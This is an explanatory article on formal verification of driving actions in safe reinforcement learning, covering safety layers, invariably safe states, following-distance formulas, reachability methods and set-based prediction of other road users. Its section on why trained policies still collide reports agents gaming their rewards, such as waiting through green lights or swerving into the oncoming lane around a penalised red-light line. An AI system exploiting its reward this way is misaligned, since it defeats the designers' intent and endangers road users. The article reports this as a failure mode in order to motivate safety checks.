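# Formal verification of driving actions in safe reinforcement learning, and what to do when no discrete action is safe

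## Reinforcement learning for driving and why its actions need checking

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In driving, the agent controls a simulated or real car, called the ego vehicle, and earns reward for reaching its destination without hitting anything. Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Some researchers combine the two by adding a safety layer, which is software that checks each action the agent proposes before the car carries it out. The safety layer allows an action only if it can prove that the ego vehicle will cause no collision, given a stated model of how cars move and how other road users may behave. At a busy intersection, it sometimes cannot find such a proof for any of the available actions.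 The car is still moving and must do something, so its designers need a fallback that preserves the safety guarantee.

### The learning loop

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a junction where it has to turn left, and another car is coming the other way. The state is a set of numbers giving the ego vehicle's speed, its distance to the junction, and the other car's distance and speed. The action is what the agent does in that state, such as braking at 2 m/s². The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a reward, a number that is positive for progress and strongly negative for a crash. The agent picks its next action based on the new state, and the loop repeats until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network.

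Learning means adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. This matters for safety because the expected value is an average over everything that might happen, and many quick turns can outweigh a rare crash in that average.

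A policy starts out with random settings, so the agent has to explore by trying actions, including bad ones. Krasowski points out that this exploration conflicts with any guarantee of safety. In the plain version of the method, the agent learns not to pull out in front of a lorry by doing it and being penalised. It also needs a great deal of practice. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained one policy on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, which took 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody could collect that much driving on real roads, so most of the learning happens in simulators.

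*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the most common learning algorithm in this area. PPO alternates between letting the current policy drive for a while and adjusting it so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. The adjustments tend to stay small because PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, away from its value before the update.

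### How current driving systems use it

Developers train many recent driving models to imitate recorded human driving and then refine them, and reinforcement learning is one of the main refinement methods. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models, in which one network takes in camera images and navigation commands and outputs a planned path. A known weakness of imitation alone is that a small error in lane position leads to a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger, until the car leaves the road. An agent that practises in a simulator experiences the consequences of its own errors and can learn to recover from them.

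Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses the method too. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner training loop in which the driving software collects rewards and penalties in simulation. Other groups use no human examples and train by self-play, where copies of one policy drive all the moving cars and learn from meeting each other. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a small "teacher" this way with PPO, giving it the exact positions of surrounding objects. A larger camera-based network then learned from the teacher, because training the large network directly with reinforcement learning would have taken too much computing time.

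More training improves driving policies. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples in the CARLA simulator, with larger training batches, and its policy's driving score rose from 31 to 64. The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions, so a perfect drive would score 100.

### Why a trained policy still collides

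One problem is that the reward only approximates good driving. Jaeger and colleagues found that with one popular reward, the agent sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It earned points for standing still at red, and red phases in the simulator were long, so waiting for the next one earned more reward than driving on. Sisask and colleagues found a more dangerous behavior in a simulator that represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized crossing it. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected were of this kind. The others occurred mostly because their simulator and the test benchmark differed on when a car counts as having run a red light.

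Even if the reward had no loopholes, the agent would still maximize an average, so it could accept some risk of collision. In a 2022 study of urban intersections, reprinted in Krasowski's dissertation, Krasowski, Yinqiang Zhang and Matthias Althoff gave their agent +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −10 for running out of time. Suppose the agent must either take a risky gap now or wait until time runs out, and that taking the gap leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise to the goal. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards for progress, taking the gap has an average reward of 50 − 100p, which is better than −10 whenever p is below 0.6. A heavier collision penalty would lower that threshold, but no finite penalty would bring it to zero, and a very heavy one may teach the agent never to enter the junction.

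After 500,000 training steps, agents that relied on the reward alone for safety still collided in 4.1%, 7.2% and 1.4% of the test scenarios at three intersections in Aachen, Germany. These figures exclude crashes that other vehicles caused, such as a car hitting the ego vehicle from behind.

An agent can also meet states that it never encountered in training. Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia and tested in CARLA's artificial towns, where the policy sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish. They suspect that the training map had no turns of that shape. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, treat this as the central safety problem for neural driving models. They describe how a disturbance, such as another car running a red light, pushes the vehicle into states with little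 training data, from which the policy may not recover. A neural network outputs an action in every state, familiar or not, and ordinary training does not certify that the action is safe.

### Discrete and continuous actions

What a safety layer has to check depends on which actions the agent can propose. With discrete actions, the agent chooses from a finite set. The set in the Aachen study has 63 actions, each combining a lane choice (change left, stay, change right), a direction at the next intersection (left, straight, right) and one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s². An action like "stay in lane, go straight, brake at 2 m/s²" does not specify the exact movement, so a conventional trajectory planner works out the path and speed profile that carry it out.

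With continuous actions, the agent chooses real numbers from a range. These may be controls, such as an acceleration between −8 and 8 m/s², or they may describe a path. In *CLEAR* (2026), an existing driving model proposes a path, and the policy shifts several points on it sideways and sets a final speed. A controller then converts the result into vehicle commands.

Menus of discrete actions suit decisions with few options. They keep learning and checking manageable, since a safety layer can check the entries one by one, but they are coarse. Sisask and colleagues used a menu of low-level controls, with seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles. Early agents struggled to keep the car aligned with the road because the original menu held only sharp steering angles, so the researchers had to replace some of these with gentler ones. A continuous range includes the actions between menu entries,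 which matters when the only safe response is one of them. However, the agent usually needs more training, and the safety layer cannot test the infinitely many candidate actions individually.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Methods called "safe reinforcement learning" differ widely in what they guarantee. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by the strength of that guarantee.

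The weakest form of safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint. The designer adds a collision penalty to the reward, or has the learning algorithm maximise reward while keeping some measure of risk below a limit. The agent can still try any action, so it is usually unsafe early in training and becomes safer later, but its safety is never formally guaranteed. These methods are attractive because they don't require a model of the car or of traffic. Krasowski and colleagues consider them promising where an unsafe action does little damage, but at an intersection it can do serious damage.

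Probabilistic guarantees quantify the remaining risk. One method in Krasowski's dissertation draws K journeys at random and scores each by how well it satisfies the safety specification. With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ, the probability that a new journey from the same distribution scores at least as well as the worst one in the sample is at least 1 − ε. If 459 sampled journeys are all safe, one can be 99% confident that at least 99% of such journeys are safe. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million safe journeys. The method needs no explicit model of the system and can handle unbounded disturbances. However, the bound covers only journeys drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer holds if traffic patterns change or, strictly speaking, if the policy is trained further.

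Hard guarantees rule out all violations, both during training and in use. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods that give such guarantees. These methods need a formal specification of safety and a model that covers all possible safety-relevant behavior of the ego vehicle and its surroundings. Because no software can rule out being hit by a driver who ignores traffic rules, the guarantee for road traffic is usually limited to legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as others follow the assumed rules.

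A safety guarantee can also weaken when it is implemented. Guan and Li prove that their edited policy returns the car to safety from every state where a return is possible, assuming that the car and its surroundings move in an exactly predictable way. Their implementation, however, uses neural networks to estimate which states those are. Across 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the method cut safety incidents by 48%, a large improvement that still left about half of them.

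### Checking the whole policy or checking each action

A policy could be proved safe at two stages. Offline verification is the attempt to show, before deployment, that the finished policy behaves safely in every state it could meet. This can work for small problems. For instance, Bastani and colleagues converted a learned policy into a decision tree, which is simple enough for an automatic solver to analyse.

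Offline verification is impractical in open traffic, mainly because there are too many possible situations. The agent in the Aachen study reads 40 continuous quantities at each decision, and allowing just ten values for each gives 10⁴⁰ combinations. Verification tools can handle many states at once, but someone would still have to specify in advance every road layout and traffic arrangement the car might encounter. Any change to the policy would also invalidate the proof. Because the policy changes constantly during training, offline verification cannot protect the learning phase.

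Online verification is a much smaller problem because, at each decision, the safety layer checks only the actions available in the car's current situation. It examines the actions the neural network proposes, not how the network arrived at them, so the same check works for untrained and fully trained policies. However, the check must be done under time pressure. In the Aachen study, the agent normally makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, and the safety layer starts its check at least one step of 0.04 seconds early so that, on a real car, the result would be ready when the current plan runs out. The check can also be no more reliable than its traffic model, and a cautious model will lead it to reject many actions that would have turned out to be safe.

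Industry has adopted a similar arrangement. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driving software proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer AI-based, and its account gives no formal proof of what the layer will catch, so the layer is better seen as related to provably safe methods than as one of them.

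A safety layer can prevent an agent from executing unverified actions in three ways. Action replacement swaps an unverified action for a verified one that need not resemble it, such as a prepared braking manoeuvre. Action projection changes an unverified action to the closest action verified as safe, so a request to accelerate at 3 m/s² might be reduced to 1.8 m/s². Action masking limits the agent's options to verified actions before it chooses.

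## What it means for an action to be verified safe

A safety layer decides whether the ego vehicle may carry out action a in state s. Krasowski and colleagues write this decision as a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the layer has proved the action safe and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 means either that the action could lead to a collision or that it is safe but the layer could not prove it.

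Every state therefore has three sets of actions. A is the full set the agent could propose, Aₛ(s) contains the actions that really are safe in state s, and Aᵩ(s) contains the verified safe actions, those with φ(s, a) = 1. They fit inside one another:

Aᵩ(s) ⊆ Aₛ(s) ⊆ A

Suppose 20 of the 63 actions in the Aachen action set are safe at some moment, and the safety layer can prove that 12 of them are. The agent loses eight safe options, but none of the 12 it keeps can cause a collision, as long as the layer's model is right.

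### Why errors may go only one way

Safety layers tend to reject some safe actions because they over-approximate where the car could end up. Calculating that region exactly is usually too hard, so the layer computes a larger one that is sure to contain it. Suppose that after a braking manoeuvre the front of the car will be between 18.0 and 19.0 metres down the road, and the layer computes 17.5 to 19.6 metres. If an obstacle stands at 19.3 metres, the layer rejects the manoeuvre although the car would have stopped in time. If the obstacle stands at 20 metres, the whole computed region is clear, so the car's true stopping point must be too. A layer that under-approximated the region could accept a manoeuvre that ends in a crash.

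This reasoning works only if the model is conformant, Krasowski and colleagues' term for one that leaves out no relevant behaviour, disturbance or measurement error. The model can be much simpler than the simulator in which the agent trains, provided that it errs on the side of including too much. If the model assumes dry asphalt and the road is icy, the proof is still mathematically valid but doesn't apply to the real car.

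Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, measured both kinds of error for a simple car model on a race track. They compared several safety certificates, functions whose sign indicates whether a state is safe, with a reference safe set computed numerically. One learned certificate had a "false safe" rate of about 1.5%, and the car collided in about 1% of trials. Another had a false safe rate of zero to two decimal places but a "false unsafe" rate of 37%. With it, the car never collided and got further round the track than with the reference set. The excess caution did no harm on that empty track, but in dense traffic only a few safe actions may exist, and a layer that rejects a third of the safe states could easily reject every one of those actions.

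### From one safe step to a safe journey

Krasowski and colleagues set φ(s, a) = 1 only if every state that could follow satisfies the safety specification and has at least one verified safe action. Without the second condition, the car might reach a collision-free state with no safe way to continue. They call a state with at least one verified safe action provably safe.

Their Proposition 1 states that if the system starts in a provably safe state, a sequence of verified safe actions exists that keeps it safe until the end of the episode, meaning one complete run of the task. The proof is a short induction:

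1. The starting state s₀ is provably safe, so it has at least one verified safe action. The car takes one.
2. The next state, s₁, is one of the states that the check covered, whatever the other road users did within the model. So s₁ is safe and has a verified safe action of its own.
3. That makes s₁ provably safe, and the same argument applies to s₁, then s₂, and so on.

If the episode has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, since the car needs no further action. The argument holds however the agent picks among the verified actions, but only if it starts in a state with at least one verified action. A layer that rejected every action in every state would also satisfy the two conditions, but it would have no provably safe state to start from.

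Wang and colleagues caution that a practical check should consider what happens between time steps as well as at them. A car travelling at 14 m/s moves 56 centimetres in one 0.04-second step.

The value of φ in one state depends on its value in the next, so the calculation needs a stopping point. One option is to compute a control-invariant set in advance. From any state in such a set, some control can always keep the system inside it. The online check then only has to confirm that every possible next state lies in the set. Krasowski and colleagues did this for their pendulum and quadrotor experiments.

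The other option is to extend the candidate action into a complete plan. The layer adds a fixed sequence of further actions, such as braking to a stop, and checks that the whole plan is collision-free and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. One step later, the rest of that plan is still valid, so the car always has at least one verified option. This suits traffic better because a control-invariant set would depend on what every other car on the road might do next. The method still requires a definition of which final states count as safe.

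### Inevitable collision states and invariably safe states

A plan can be collision-free and still end just before an unavoidable crash. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. A plan covering only the next 0.05 seconds would contain no collision, since the vehicle would travel 1.4 metres. The region where a crash is unavoidable grows quickly with speed. With braking at 8 m/s² and no room to steer around the wall, it extends about half a metre from the wall at 10 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h.

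In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama gave that name to states from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the vehicle follows. Identifying these states is difficult because it means ruling out every possible escape over unlimited time. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations were either overly conservative or failed to give a proper guarantee, and indefinite safety could be ensured only in special cases.

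Other road users make it harder still. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, point out that most methods for finding inevitable collision states online could handle only one predicted trajectory for each road user. They instead looked for invariably safe states, from which the ego vehicle can stay collision-free forever under every movement that a set-based prediction allows the other road users.

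Inevitable collision states and invariably safe states are not exact opposites when the future is uncertain. Suppose a car ahead might swerve left or right, and the ego vehicle must commit to one side before it can tell which. The ego vehicle could escape in either case if it knew the other car's choice, so the state is not an inevitable collision state under either prediction. But no single decision works for both, so the state is not invariably safe. A safety layer that relied on one predicted trajectory could accept it.

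Pek and Althoff define a state as invariably safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another invariably safe state. The recursion starts with states in which the car is stopped behind another stopped vehicle. Traffic rules allow the car to wait there, and assuming nobody reverses, it can do so indefinitely without causing a collision. They then run the induction of Proposition 1 in reverse, working backwards from this set in short time intervals and adding the states from which the car can reach the set without a collision.

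In a simulated test of this idea, the ego vehicle overtakes one car on an urban road and pulls in behind another. Two 3.5-second plans were collision-free. One ended at 10.3 m/s, and the other ended 2.7 metres further on at 11.1 m/s. Only the slower plan ended in an invariably safe state. After the faster one, the ego vehicle was not guaranteed to be able to stop without hitting the car in front.

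### The safe following distance

Stopping distances explain the difference between those two endings. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. It also travels δv metres during the reaction time δ before it starts braking.

Let vₑ and aₑ be the ego vehicle's speed and braking rate, and vₗ and aₗ those of the car ahead, the leader. In the worst case the leader brakes as hard as it can, without warning. It stops vₗ²/(2aₗ) metres further on, while the ego vehicle stops after δvₑ + vₑ²/(2aₑ) metres. The ego vehicle ends up behind the leader if the gap between them is larger than

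d = δvₑ + vₑ²/(2aₑ) − vₗ²/(2aₗ)

If d is negative, the required gap is zero.

Pek and Althoff's overtaking example shows how the formula works. The cars are 3 metres long and can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The leader starts with its centre at 43.8 metres, travelling at 11.1 m/s. If it brakes fully from the start, it stops after 11.1²/16 = 7.7 metres, with its rear bumper at 50.0 metres. It will have stopped by the time either plan ends, so vₗ is zero.

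With the slower plan, the ego vehicle's front bumper is then at 38.7 metres. At 10.3 m/s it needs 3.1 metres for the reaction time and 6.6 metres for braking, a total of 9.7 metres, and it has 11.3. With the faster plan its front bumper is at 41.4 metres. At 11.1 m/s it needs 11.0 metres and has only 8.6, so it would hit the stationary car at about 6 m/s. (This ignores the bends in the road, which slightly reduce how hard the car can brake.)

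The formula has an exception that is easy to miss. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) set out to turn the Vienna Convention's rule, which describes a safe distance without giving a number, into a precise condition. They proved their results in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Assuming zero reaction time, they found that comparing stopping points is not enough if the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and stops first. The cars can then collide while both are still moving, even though the formula puts the ego vehicle's stopping point behind the leader's.

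For instance, suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop and the leader needs 28.1, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the ego vehicle is initially closing in at 5 m/s, so it needs a gap of more than (20 − 15)²/(2 × (8 − 4)) = 3.1 metres to slow to the leader's speed before hitting it. Pek and Althoff avoid this case by assuming that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the machine-checked proofs under the same title in a public archive for Isabelle.

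The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses another well-known rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets the distance for the case where the following car accelerates during its response time and then brakes only at a comfortable rate, while the leader makes an emergency stop. For two cars at 20 m/s with a response time of 0.3 seconds and emergency braking at 8 m/s², the simple formula gives 6 metres. If the following car first accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at only 4 m/s², the required distance rises to about 34 metres.

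*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that this larger distance is the smallest that prevents collisions under the rule's assumptions. Each distance is correct for a different worst case, and a safety layer that used the larger one would reject many more actions.

### The invariably safe braking set

Computing every invariably safe state is too slow for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff use an under-approximation, a smaller set that is quick to calculate and contains only invariably safe states. It includes states in which the ego vehicle keeps the safe following distance, and those in which it could swerve into the next lane in time and keep a safe distance there.

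For the urban example, the calculation and the check of the final state together took less than 0.3 milliseconds, once the predictions of the other cars' movements were available. This time grows linearly with the number of road users. To gauge how conservative their approximation was, Pek and Althoff also computed an outer limit beyond which no escape is possible. The approximation's boundary was never more than 3.1 metres from this limit, roughly the length of one of the simulated cars. Some states in that gap are safe, because the last possible escape usually combines braking with steering, and the approximation considers them separately.

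The safety layer in the Aachen study uses only the first group, which Krasowski calls the invariably safe braking set. A state belongs to this set if the ego vehicle is within the speed limit and at least the safe distance behind every position the car ahead could occupy. Leaving out the swerving states makes the check faster, which matters because training repeats it over many decisions.

It also makes the check stricter. In another of Pek and Althoff's examples, the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car 15 metres ahead, travelling at 13.5 m/s, cuts into its lane. The bumper-to-bumper gap is 12 metres, but the safe distance is 6 + 25 − 11.4 = 19.6 metres, so the state is outside the braking set. It is still invariably safe, because the left lane is free and the ego vehicle has another 0.15 seconds before it must start to swerve. A layer that checks only braking would treat this state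 as unsafe.

The induction works only with a subset of the invariably safe states that the car can stay inside, and not every subset has this property. The braking set does, because if a car in the set immediately brakes as hard as the formula assumes, it will stay in the set until it stops.

Planners can also combine these sets. For a car approaching a T-junction with its route undecided, Pek and Althoff used the states that are safe both for going straight and for turning right. *Provably-Safe Cooperative Driving via Invariably Safe Sets* (Irani Liu, Pek and Althoff, 2020) extended the approach to groups of cooperating cars, which negotiate when their safe sets conflict.

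### Four ways to compute the safety function

Following distances are only one part of φ. Researchers have built complete safety functions with several verification methods, which differ in the problems they can handle and in when the hard computation takes place.

| Method | What it can handle | When most of the work happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based reachability | Continuous motion with bounded disturbances | While driving, for each candidate plan | Computed regions widen with time |
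| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Continuous motion against a worst-case opponent; finds the largest safe set | Usually before driving | About six state variables |
| Model checking of temporal logic | Rules about the order and timing of events | Mostly before driving | Small, finite sets of states |
| Theorem proving in differential dynamic logic | Continuous motion mixed with discrete decisions, for all values at once | Before driving | Finding the proof |

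Set-based reachability starts from the car's current state and computes forward, step by step, a region containing everywhere the car could be if it followed a candidate plan. It also computes a region for each of the other road users, covering every movement feasible for them, and checks whether any of these regions overlap the car's. Because it handles each road user separately, adding another car adds one more region rather than another dimension to a joint problem. However, the other road users' regions can grow rapidly because they cover every feasible movement, so a plan that looks several seconds ahead may fail the check for lack of free space.

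Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead works out in advance which states are safe, and so in principle misses none of them. It assigns each state a value V(s), the smallest margin to failure that the car will have if it acts as well as possible from then on. States with V(s) ≥ 0 are safe. If l(s) is the current margin and s′ the next state, then for a system without disturbances

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

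A state therefore has a non-negative value exactly when it is safe now and some action leads to another state with a non-negative value. These two requirements correspond to the two conditions behind Proposition 1. If an opponent or a disturbance can affect the next state, the calculation uses the worst next state it could cause.

The usual way to solve this equation is on a grid covering all combinations of the state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. Wang and colleagues modelled one race car on an empty track with five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and their grid had about 159 million points. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at six variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a similar limit of five or six, with computing times of seconds to minutes.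 Adding one other car, described only by its position and speed along a lane, would bring the total to seven variables.

Faster hardware has helped with small problems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to run while a robot is moving. That speed requires a coarse grid with 31 points per variable, which would be 1.7 metres apart on a 50-metre stretch of road. With 51 points per variable, the solver took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates of a controller running 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Grid solutions are also approximations that become exact only as the spacing shrinks, so states close to the boundary of the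 safe set need an extra margin before a safety layer can treat them as proved safe.

Neural networks can approximate V for much larger problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. However, Wang and colleagues stress that a learned certificate carries no guarantee until someone verifies it, and the verification that scales best is statistical. They simulated a seven-variable race car from a million starting states for two seconds each, which supports the claim that at most 1% of the certified states are unsafe. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) also obtains probabilistic guarantees, for a 12-dimensional drone race. As of late 2026, then, high dimension is no longer much of an obstacle to estimating a safe set,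 but it is still an obstacle to computing one with a hard guarantee. Worst-case checks of learned certificates exist, but they require known dynamics or extra conditions on the network.

Model checking suits rules that require more than avoiding a region. Temporal logic can express requirements such as "after stopping at the line, do not enter until the junction is clear". In the approach Krasowski and colleagues describe, software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress through the rule, and identifies which actions can never lead to a violation. Building the automaton takes time exponential in the number of discrete states, and the online check becomes exponentially slower as the formula gets longer. The method is therefore limited to small, discrete problems. Urban traffic, with dozens of continuous quantities, is far too large for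 it.

Temporal logic can still be useful in traffic if another method models how vehicles move. *SanDRA* (2025) writes the German safe-distance rule as a temporal logic formula and uses reachability analysis to check whether driving decisions proposed by a large language model comply with it.

Theorem proving avoids listing states. Differential dynamic logic is a language for describing systems that mix discrete decisions, such as whether to brake, with continuous motion given by differential equations. A proof in this logic can cover every speed and distance at once. The main step is usually finding a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each cycle of the controller preserves. For two cars approaching each other in the same lane, *Slow Down, Move Over* uses the condition that the points where they could stop have not crossed. Once the proof is complete, the online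 check can take as little computation as evaluating an inequality.

Fulton and Platzer used this approach for reinforcement learning in 2018 and 2019, masking the discrete actions of an agent that controlled the speed of a car following another. Their examples show the method's strength but also its narrow range, since following one car is much simpler than crossing a junction. Finding proofs has also required expertise. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes theorem provers as harder to master than other verification tools. Even for the safe following distance, Rizaldi and colleagues had to work out the conditions by hand, because the formula had seven variables and appeared too complex for the automatic procedure they had.

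The methods can be combined. The Aachen safety layer uses set-based prediction to find where other cars could be, which changes from moment to moment. It then applies a following-distance rule derived from Rizaldi and colleagues' formula, so it does not have to repeat the reasoning about two braking cars on the road.

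## Predicting what other road users could do

To prove that an action is collision-free, a safety layer must account for every place other road users could be while the ego vehicle carries it out. Most driving software instead estimates what each road user will probably do, as a single path, a few weighted paths or a probability distribution over positions.

These forecasts help a car drive smoothly, but they cannot support a hard guarantee. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* that a plan checked against the most likely motion can still end in a collision if another driver does something else. A probability distribution gives an estimate of the collision risk, but Althoff and Magdici note in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that it cannot prove a manoeuvre is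 collision-free. Small error rates also add up. If a forecast contains each car's actual movement 99% of the time and errors are independent, then with ten cars nearby, at least one forecast is wrong in almost 10% of decisions.

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) proposes planning for every movement by other road users that is both physically possible and lawful. This includes emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving through a town at 120 km/h. Set-based prediction computes a region that contains all the positions these movements could lead to. Koschi explains that if the ego vehicle had to plan for everything physically possible, it could not safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because any oncoming car might swerve and any pedestrian might leap into the road.

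### How SPOT builds the predicted region

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built their safety layer on SPOT, an open-source prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich. Koschi and Althoff explain in *SPOT* that the tool over-approximates the region each car could occupy by using several simplified models, called abstractions. Each abstraction enforces only some of the limits on a car, so it allows at least everything the real car could lawfully do.

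The acceleration-bounded abstraction treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. If the car kept its current velocity, it would reach some point c after t seconds. With acceleration allowed, it must be within a circle around c of radius

r = ½at²

SPOT then enlarges this region by half the car's length and width in each direction, since a car is not a point.

The lane-following abstraction adds the assumptions that the car stays in lanes with its own direction of travel, does not reverse, and drives no faster than a set multiple of the speed limit, usually 1.2. It also accounts for limited engine power at higher speeds. To find how far along the lane the car could get, SPOT measures distance along the inside edge of each bend, jumping to the other edge where the bend changes direction. This gives an upper bound on how far a real car could get, although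 no real car could drive that path. The abstraction allows the car to be anywhere across the width of its permitted lanes.

With only these two abstractions, the prediction would include a car in the next lane cutting in directly in front of the ego vehicle, which could block the road. The safe-distance abstraction rules out these manoeuvres. Traffic rules forbid a driver from merging so closely that the following car could not stop in time, so SPOT reserves a zone around the ego vehicle that cars in neighbouring lanes may not enter. For example, a car travelling at 27 m/s must leave about 32 metres when merging in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 33 m/s, given braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

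If O₁ is the acceleration-bounded region, O₂ the lane-following region and O₃ the reserved zone, the final prediction at time t is

O(t) = (O₁(t) ∩ O₂(t)) \ O₃(t)

SPOT keeps the overlap of O₁ and O₂ and cuts out the reserved zone, O₃. The result still contains every lawful movement. A lawful driver cannot exceed the acceleration limit, so the car stays inside O₁. Keeping to the permitted lanes and speeds keeps it inside O₂, and respecting the safe distance keeps it out of O₃.

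SPOT subtracts the reserved zone, O₃, from its prediction, so O₃ may be too small but never too large, whereas the reverse holds for O₁ and O₂. Koschi and Althoff therefore calculate O₃ with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of the human value of about one second. The shorter reaction time gives a smaller safe distance, so SPOT removes less from the prediction.

In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the method to pedestrians, cyclists and hidden road users, and added limits based on turning circles and right of way. They point out that if programmers leave out a traffic rule, the predicted region becomes larger than necessary but still contains every lawful movement.

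### How the region grows with time

For example, a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a straight road with a 50 km/h limit. It can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², and the prediction allows speeds up to 60 km/h. The table shows how many metres ahead of its starting point the centre of the car could be if engine limits are ignored.

| Time ahead | Radius of the circle | Acceleration limit only | With the speed cap and no reversing | Length of that stretch |
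|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.6 m | 4.9 to 6.2 m | 4.9 to 6.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 s | 4 m | 9.9 to 17.9 m | 9.9 to 16.2 m | 6.3 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 11.8 to 43.8 m | 12.1 to 32.9 m | 20.8 m |
| 3 s | 36 m | 5.7 to 77.7 m | 12.1 to 49.5 m | 37.5 m |

At 0.4 seconds the traffic rules make no visible difference, because the car can do little in that time. By 3 seconds they roughly halve the stretch of road the car might occupy. The lower end stays at 12.1 metres because a car that brakes fully stops there and may not reverse. Even with the rules, the stretch is about six times as long at 3 seconds as at 1 second.

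Because of this growth, Koschi and Althoff designed SPOT for checking short plans. They suggest that the car plan its longer route with a forecast of likely behaviour and use the set-based prediction to verify only the first part. If the software cannot verify the next part in time, the car switches to a fail-safe manoeuvre it verified earlier.

The predictions are quick to compute. At a junction in Munich, SPOT took 0.012 to 0.025 seconds per car to predict 3 seconds ahead. A computer with several cores can compute the predictions for several road users in parallel.

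A safety layer also has to check the time between its prediction steps. Suppose it checks positions only every 0.5 seconds, and a car 4.8 metres long crosses the path of an ego vehicle 2 metres wide. The car has to move 6.8 metres to cross the path completely. At 50 km/h it moves 6.9 metres between checks, so it could be just short of the path at one check and past it at the next, and the safety layer would miss a collision in between.

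SPOT avoids this by predicting a region for each whole interval, such as everywhere the car could be at any moment between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds from now. For the acceleration-bounded abstraction, it draws a six-sided polygon that encloses the circles at the start and end of the interval and everywhere the car could be in between. If the ego vehicle's region for that interval doesn't overlap the polygon, the two cars cannot touch during that interval.

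### Why assuming hard braking is not enough

A simpler way to be cautious is to assume that every car ahead stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. This is the worst case for a car following another in the same lane. But a car that changes lanes may be more dangerous to the ego vehicle than one that brakes. Sideways movement has no single worst case, because which lane is more dangerous for the other car to enter depends on where the ego vehicle is going.

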